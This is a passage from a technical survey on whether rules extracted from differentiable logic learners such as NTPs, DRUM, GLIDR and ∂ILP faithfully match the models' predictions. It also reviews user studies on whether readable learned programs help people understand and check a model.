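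A faster version works on one dataset at a time. For each prediction, it counts the paths the model could have used and writes a rule that requires those paths. These rules are sound on any data and derive every prediction on the chosen dataset, but they may miss predictions on new data. Wang and colleagues extracted them in under three minutes in every test.

A faithful rule can still look strange if the model has learned something strange. On Family, MMDRUM's highest-ranked rules were sensible, such as that a brother's daughter is a niece. SMDRUM also printed

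```
sister(X, Y) :- sister(X, Z), sister(Z, Y),
                sister(X, W), brother(Y, W).
```

The first two conditions are enough on their own, except that they let X be her own sister. The last condition needlessly restricts the rule to sisters of men. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting, a fault that someone checking the model would want to see.

Checking one rule doesn't require extracting them all. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) gives a test of whether a particular rule is sound for certain graph neural networks. The test relies on monotonicity, which means that adding facts never lowers a prediction's score. The flu model is also monotonic, and a single case in which Alice meets one flu patient and the model predicts nothing is enough to show that its contact rule is unsound.

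### Predictions that use no rule

The original neural theorem prover (NTP) doesn't count matches, because it uses only the best proof. Its mismatch comes from soft unification.

Suppose an NTP predicts every fact that scores above 0.5. One of the rules that Rocktäschel and Riedel printed for Countries concerns neighbours of neighbours and has a confidence of 0.32. Since a proof can't score higher than the confidence of any rule it uses, this rule can never produce a prediction. But someone who ran the printed rule in Prolog could derive the regions of many countries. Unless the NTP has other proofs for all those conclusions, the printed rule is unsound.

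Keeping only rules with a confidence above 0.5 solves this problem. If known facts match all of a printed rule's conditions exactly, the only imperfect matches are between the rule's learned vectors and the predicates printed in their place. The proof's score then equals the rule's confidence, which is above 0.5, so the NTP makes the same prediction as the rule. This holds if the prover searches every proof, but a prover that keeps only a few matches at each step may miss this proof.

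Completeness is harder to achieve because an NTP can make a prediction without using any rule. In the example from de Jong and Sha, the query HasSibling(emily) can match the fact HasBrother(emily) directly. If the two predicates are 0.1 apart, the proof is

```
query:  HasSibling(emily)
fact:   HasBrother(emily)
match:  HasSibling ~ HasBrother    0.90
rule:   none
```

The NTP predicts with a score of 0.90 that Emily has a sibling, even if its list of rules is empty. Constants can match approximately too, so a fact about Abe can support a prediction about Homer.

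A full proof trace lists the facts and any rule that the prover used, the values of the variables, and the similarity of each approximate match. Because the original NTP's score comes from one proof, this trace fully accounts for the score. The share of predictions whose best proof uses a rule would be a simple measure of how much the printed rules explain, but Rocktäschel and Riedel don't report it.

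Ordinary logic could, in principle, also describe all the NTP's predictions at a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. A proof scores above 0.5 only if every match in it does, so it only matters whether each similarity is above 0.5. The description would need the rules, with their learned predicates left unnamed, and a list of every pair of symbols similar enough to match. Countries has 272 places, so the list could contain up to 36,856 pairs of different places, plus the pairs of predicates. The list would also change with the threshold, and most NTP experiments rank facts instead of using a single threshold.

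Rocktäschel and Riedel describe how to print an NTP's rules, but they don't prove that these rules account for its predictions, and the printed rules alone can't explain the predictions. Tena Cucala and colleagues place NTPs among the systems that provide no way to extract rules, which is too harsh because the rules can be printed.

Some later provers are also harder to describe with rules. DeepSoftLog combines proofs as probabilities, so two independent proofs with a probability of 0.4 each give a combined probability of 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction requires both proofs, much as the flu diagnosis required two contacts. Combining proofs this way helped training, but it brings back the problem of counting them.

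### What rounding loses

Even a model that doesn't count can lose accuracy when its weights are turned into yes-or-no choices. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) describes a forward learner whose rules can contain branches and loops as well as chains. It combines conditions with a minimum and keeps its values between 0 and 1, so it doesn't count once its weights are all 0 or 1. Replacing the trained model with its extracted rules still reduced the mean reciprocal rank from 0.90 to 0.66 on Family, from 0.72 to 0.61 on Kinship and from 0.81 to 0.67 on UMLS.

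The extracted rules sometimes contain an "or" because the model has divided its weight between several relations:

```
niece(X, Y) :- niece(X, Z), (aunt(Y, X) or uncle(Y, X)),
               brother(Y, Z).
```

The last condition requires Y to be somebody's brother, so Y can't be an aunt, and half of the "or" is useless. Johnson and colleagues think the model was caught between a rule for aunts and a rule for uncles. They tried several ways of extracting rules, and none worked best for every rule.

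Even when every weight is 0 or 1, GLIDR can also predict a fact that its printed rule doesn't derive if the rule's variables form a loop. It checks the links between variables separately, so it can accept a loop in which each link is possible but no single choice of people satisfies them all.

Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, show in detail how rounding can change a rule. Their networks have a layer of soft "and" nodes followed by a layer of soft "or" nodes. Each input x is 1 for true and -1 for false, and an "and" node outputs true if this sum is positive:

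```
sum of w × x  +  largest |w|  -  sum of all |w|
```

In their example, the weights for conditions a1 to a5 are -6, -2, -2, 2 and -6. The node's sum is highest when a4 is true and the others are false, which gives 18 + 6 - 18 = 6. Changing one of a2, a3 or a4 lowers the sum to 2, which still counts as true. Changing two of them lowers it to -2, and changing a1 or a5 lowers it to -6 or less. The node is therefore true only when a1 and a5 are false and at least two of these hold: a2 is false, a3 is false, a4 is true.

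The usual way to extract a rule is to choose a cut-off, set every weight whose magnitude is above it to 6 or -6, and set the rest to 0. No cut-off gives a rule that matches this node. If the cut-off is below 2, the rule requires all five conditions and covers only one of the four cases in which the node outputs true. If it is between 2 and 6, the rule requires only a1 and a5 to be false, so it covers all four cases but also four in which the node outputs false.

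Baugh and colleagues instead split the node into three rules that together match it exactly. Each rule leaves out one of the conditions that have small weights. Baugh and colleagues prove that such a split always exists when the inputs are exactly true or false. The "or" layer doesn't always receive such inputs, so they still round its weights in the usual way.

They tested both methods on ten datasets. The table shows how much the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell on some of them.

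| Dataset | Rounding only | Splitting "and" nodes first |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Genes in budding yeast | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Car ratings | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Diabetes | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Forest cover | 0.036 | 0.043 |

Splitting reduced the loss on every dataset except forest cover, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a node.

Training can also encourage weights that round cleanly, as *ANDRE* does with its extra losses. Baugh and colleagues penalise weights that are far from all of -6, 0 and 6, but their networks still often learn nodes like the one above.

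The loss from rounding can be much larger when there are many classes. In *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023) trained an earlier version to identify birds from attributes such as bill colour. Their score reaches 1 only if the model always chooses the correct species and no other. Rounding had no effect with up to 20 species, but with 200 it reduced the score from 0.948 to 0.225. Baugh and colleagues think the main difficulty was keeping the rules for different species from applying to the same bird.

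### Checking the rule instead of the network

A more direct solution is to use the network only to suggest rules, then run the rules without it. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026) does this in part of a system that runs logic programs and neural networks on graphics processors. The system includes a differentiable ILP learner and checks each learned rule as an ordinary yes-or-no rule before adding it to the program.

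XLOG accepts the rule only if it derives every positive training example and no negative one. The rule must also pass an audit of the new facts it derives, preserve all protected facts, reach a minimum F1 score on held-out examples and use only relations with declared argument types. Two further checks test it on held-out positives and negatives. If the user supplies no held-out examples, or training hasn't converged, XLOG leaves the decision to a person. XLOG also reports other candidate rules that explain the data, but these don't affect its decision.

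The printed rule then matches the program's predictions, because the program runs that rule. But requiring a perfect fit to the training data removes much of the noise tolerance that made differentiable ILP attractive. One wrong label can block the correct rule, as it can in an exact discrete learner. Dubrovin and colleagues describe this part of XLOG as a beta version and didn't include it in their benchmarks.

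They did benchmark another part of XLOG, which learns rules about events in surveillance videos. This part chooses between candidate rules by their scores on held-out data and ignores their trained weights. To set a minimum score, it shuffles the labels 1,000 times and measures how well the best candidate scores by chance. If no candidate does clearly better than that, it returns no rule.

In ten-fold cross-validation, XLOG always learned that a meeting starts when two people are active and close together, and it detected meetings with an F1 score of 0.73. But the videos contained duplicates, and clips of the same scene could appear in both training and test data. When Dubrovin and colleagues removed the duplicates and kept related scenes together, the F1 score fell to zero. XLOG accepted the rule in only one of the ten folds, where the rule produced 120 false detections and no correct ones.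 Nearly three quarters of the frames with meetings came from a single group of scenes, and the rule that worked on that group failed on all the others.

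## Whether readable rules help people understand and check a model

XLOG printed exactly the meeting rule that it ran, and the rule sounded sensible. Most people who read the rule would probably have approved it, but it failed on new scenes. So it is unclear how much it helps to read a printed rule, even when the rule matches the model perfectly.

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging machine learning systems partly by whether people can learn from them. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the data alone. ILP systems are strong learners by design, but showing that one is ultra-strong requires an experiment on people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still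 recommends Michie's test as a central objective for AI systems that do science.

### Applying a learned program

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) reported the first learner to pass the test for ultra-strong machine learning. They disguised the grandparent relation as made-up chemistry, and Metagol, a discrete learner, learned four rules for it from examples. The participants were 43 undergraduates who knew Prolog.

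Half of the students, 22, first saw only the examples. Thirteen tried to write the rules themselves, and one succeeded. The 21 who didn't succeed or didn't try averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. Guessing on the five yes-or-no questions would average 2.5, so presumably many of them admitted that they didn't know. After they saw Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on an equivalent test. The other half of the students, who saw the rules without first puzzling over the examples, averaged 4.33, so practice can't explain most of the gain.

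The rules clearly helped the students apply a correct program, but the experiment didn't test whether students could notice an incorrect one, which is what someone checking a model needs to know. If Metagol had learned the wrong program, the students who understood it best might have made the most mistakes.

### Predicates without names

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues looked at what makes a program hard to read. They showed 78 students four family relations, with or without an invented predicate. These are the two versions of "grandparent", with the target renamed p:

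```
p(A, B) :- father(A, C), father(C, B).
p(A, B) :- father(A, C), mother(C, B).
p(A, B) :- mother(A, C), father(C, B).
p(A, B) :- mother(A, C), mother(C, B).
```

```
p(A, B)  :- p1(A, C), p1(C, B).
p1(A, B) :- father(A, B).
p1(A, B) :- mother(A, B).
```

The second version is shorter and uses p1 to mean "parent". Some students saw q1 and q2 instead of "father" and "mother", which made the programs harder to understand.

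The table gives each program's length, counting every predicate and variable, and the students' average scores out of 7.

| Relation | Length without p1 | Length with p1 | Students who named it correctly | Their score | Score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
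| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The invented predicate didn't help in general. It gave a borderline improvement (p = 0.09) on "great-grandparent", where it removes three quarters of the program. This improvement appeared only when the other names were meaningless and nobody had asked the students to think about the meaning first.

Recursion seems to have caused more trouble than length, since "ancestor" is fairly short but had the lowest scores. Every student also saw it last, so tiredness may have contributed. Students who could name a relation answered more questions correctly, but asking them for a name beforehand didn't raise their scores. Naming a relation may therefore be a sign of understanding rather than a cause of it.

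*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used handwritten rules about the diets and illnesses of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation against the rules, or decided whether a changed input would affect it. Newly defined concepts, which resemble invented predicates, affected performance more than repeated conditions did.

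*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier account of these experiments, estimates that each extra line added three to four seconds to response time. Each new concept added about eight seconds in one setting and five in the other. People answered 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a definition wherever it applied instead of giving it a name, although Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. Accuracy changed much less, so people mostly handled harder rules by taking longer.

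In a footnote, Evans and Grefenstette concede that large programs with several invented predicates are less readable, though still easier to understand than a large table of numbers. Even a small program can be confusing. ∂ILP learned this one for multiples of 3:

```
target(X)   :- zero(X).
target(X)   :- target(Y), pred1(Y, X).
pred1(X, Y) :- succ(X, Z), pred2(Z, Y).
pred2(X, Y) :- succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y).
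```

They say that pred1(X, Y) is true if X is three greater than Y, but Y is three greater than X, because succ(0, 1) means that 1 comes after 0. This is surely just a slip, but they made it even though they designed the system and the program has only four rules.

### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a learned program could make people worse at a task. The researchers first used noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already play it well. They then disguised the game as the "Island Game", in which a player wins by holding three territories on one island or three with the same resource.

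Another discrete learner, MIPlain, learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its strategy for two moves was

```
win_2(A, B) :- move(A, B), win_2_1(B).
win_2_1(B)  :- number_of_pairs(B, x, 2), number_of_pairs(B, o, 0).
```

A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The strategy is to make two such threats at once while the opponent has none, because the opponent can block only one. Participants saw text and pictures based on the rules, with some manual editing, rather than the code.

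The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling scores on a first test. All saw nine training positions with the correct moves, and half also received explanations. The explanations helped on positions that took two moves to win (p = 0.028) and made no difference on one-move wins. On three-move wins, the scores of the group with explanations fell (p = 0.005). A trial with students adds little evidence because it had only nine usable participants, two of them without explanations.

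Ai and colleagues propose that a program has to fit within a "cognitive window" with two limits. One concerns how many programs a person would have to consider in order to learn the right one. With m templates, p predicates and j conditions in each rule, the number of programs with n rules is

```
m^n × p^((1 + j) × n)
```

MIPlain used four templates, two predicates and up to two conditions, which allow 1,024 programs with two rules, about a million with four and 34 billion with seven. The three-move strategy takes seven rules when written out in full. Ai and colleagues put the limit at two rules for the online participants and four for the students, and expect a longer program to do harm.

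The other limit concerns mental effort, which they estimate by counting the symbols a person has to keep track of while applying the program. An explanation shouldn't help unless it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. For a one-move win, MIPlain's rule is to find a winning move, which people would do anyway. Counting pairs saves effort on a two-move win because the player doesn't have to work through the opponent's replies.

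This seems plausible, but the evidence is partly circular. The limits of two and four rules are based on how much of the three-move strategy participants could describe afterwards, and the harm that confirms those limits was seen in the same trials.

Breaking a difficult program into steps may help people understand it. Ai and Langer (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity.

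*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with less encouraging results. The researchers taught people to choose the test that best narrows down a fault in an electrical circuit, using a strategy from a discrete learner called Hopper. Of the 144 participants they analysed, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read explanations written by language models and 42 read short ones written by experts. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks.

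Among the 56 people who did best on their first question, the experts' explanations helped with circuits, but the language models' explanations didn't. This result is from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. Language models acting as judges had rated the model-written explanations above hand-made templates that had worked in earlier trials, so their ratings poorly predicted which explanations would help people learn.

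### The missing trials of differentiable provers

The learned programs in all of these trials came from discrete ILP. No published study seems to have tested a differentiable prover with users. Two students checked whether DRUM's rules were true, but this did not test whether the students could predict or correct the model.

*Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022), one of the closest studies, describes a neural network that explains its predictions with logical rules. Three English speakers tried to work out the model's prediction from an explanation, and did better with rules than with explanations based on linear regression. Three people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

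Results from discrete ILP may not carry over to differentiable provers, because these print a confidence beside each rule. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) suggests that people overrate rules that have high confidence but little supporting data, and that redundant rules make a claim seem more plausible. Both are risks with an NTP, because its confidences don't measure how often a rule is right, and its many copies of each template may end up nearly the same.

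*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, 2018) reports about 3,000 judgments from crowd workers, who showed no strong preference for short rules and in some domains slightly preferred longer ones. A rule's plausibility is therefore weak evidence that a reader has understood it, let alone that it is correct.

### Interpretable by design

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals should use models people can understand, instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. She reasons that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation is right 90% of the time, a user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

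Rudin also argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate, at least when the data have meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. Having fewer inputs also reduces data-entry mistakes. If people mistype 1% of the inputs, nearly three quarters of COMPAS forms will contain an error.

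When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find and correct problems in the data, which led to larger improvements.

Some evidence on rule learners supports her. Replacing Neural-LP's sums with maximums made its extracted rules faithful without reducing its accuracy, but a similar change made DRUM less accurate on WordNet.

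The main reply is that rules can be unreadable too. A version of the DRUM flu model has a faithful rule with 102 conditions and 1,275 inequalities, which is too long to be interpretable. This contradicts Rudin's claim that if an explanation is completely faithful, the original model must have been interpretable. Rudin herself often recommends sparse models, because people can handle only about seven items at once.

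Weights make a list of rules even harder to read. In an ordinary program without recursion, a reader can work out what each rule derives by reading that rule alone. Neural-LP adds up the rules' confidences, so the reader also has to consider rules in combination, and a list of 60 rules contains 1,770 pairs. An NTP avoids this by using only the best proof, but it also falls short of Rudin's standard, because it can make predictions without using any rule.

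### Reading, editing and proving

A person can also check a program by editing it or proving something about it, and may not need to understand every line to do either. *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (Leech, Schoots and Skalse, 2020) considers both uses when it compares ILP with neural networks.

Specification means telling the learner what its program must do. In inductive logic programming (ILP), a user can write a requirement in logic and add it to the background knowledge, and the learner then has to find a program consistent with it. With neural networks, users usually add a requirement to the loss as a penalty, which the other terms in the loss may outweigh. But ILP's guarantee is weaker for learners that tolerate noise or use probabilities, and human values are hard to write in logic.

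Users also have more control over a learner's inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to generalise from examples. They can limit a program's length or choose its templates, whereas the inductive bias of a neural network is poorly understood. Leech and colleagues warn that heavy customisation comes close to writing the answer by hand, as with the NTP's templates for Countries.

ILP is robust to changes in form. Renaming a predicate doesn't affect what a discrete learner finds, while the language models that replaced Popper's solver took more rounds after the same change. Duplicate examples can change which program MaxSynth prefers, although Leech and colleagues write that duplicates make no difference in ILP. Reversing a single label can change the result completely.

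The effect of editing a rule is harder to predict in an NTP than in an ordinary logic program. If a rule in an ordinary program makes people their own siblings, a programmer can add the condition X ≠ Y and know exactly what will change. In an NTP, deleting the rule that anyone with a brother has a sibling may change nothing, because HasSibling(emily) can still match HasBrother(emily) with a score of 0.90.

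Proving a property goes further than reading, because it covers every possible set of facts. Leech and colleagues suggest adding the opposite of the desired property to the program and checking whether a contradiction follows. Suppose the property is that nobody is their own grandparent, and the usual rule is the only way to become one:

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

If Rick were his own grandparent, he would be the parent of one of his own parents. That is a contradiction if the background knowledge says that two people can't be each other's parents. Without this assumption, the rule allows people to be their own grandparents, which a reader could easily miss. Checking such properties can be very slow in the worst case for both logic programs and neural networks, but Leech and colleagues say it is often easy for learned logic programs. The proof also assumes that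 the symbols mean what their names suggest, which may be false if a network learned them from images.

An NTP can violate the property even with the correct rule and facts. To prove grandparent(rick, rick), it can use parent(rick, beth) and then approximately match parent(beth, rick) with parent(beth, morty). If everyone's vectors are 1.0 apart, the score is 0.37. The property holds if the NTP predicts only facts that score above 0.5, but fails if the threshold is 0.3. Further training could change the result.

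Leech and colleagues conclude that current systems combining ILP with neural networks tend to lose ILP's benefits. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, similarly write that hybrids are hard to explain because of their neural part. This criticism seems justified for NTPs, whose vectors remain part of every prediction. It applies less to ∂ILP on symbolic data, because when training puts all the weight on one program, people can extract that program and run, edit or verify it without the network.
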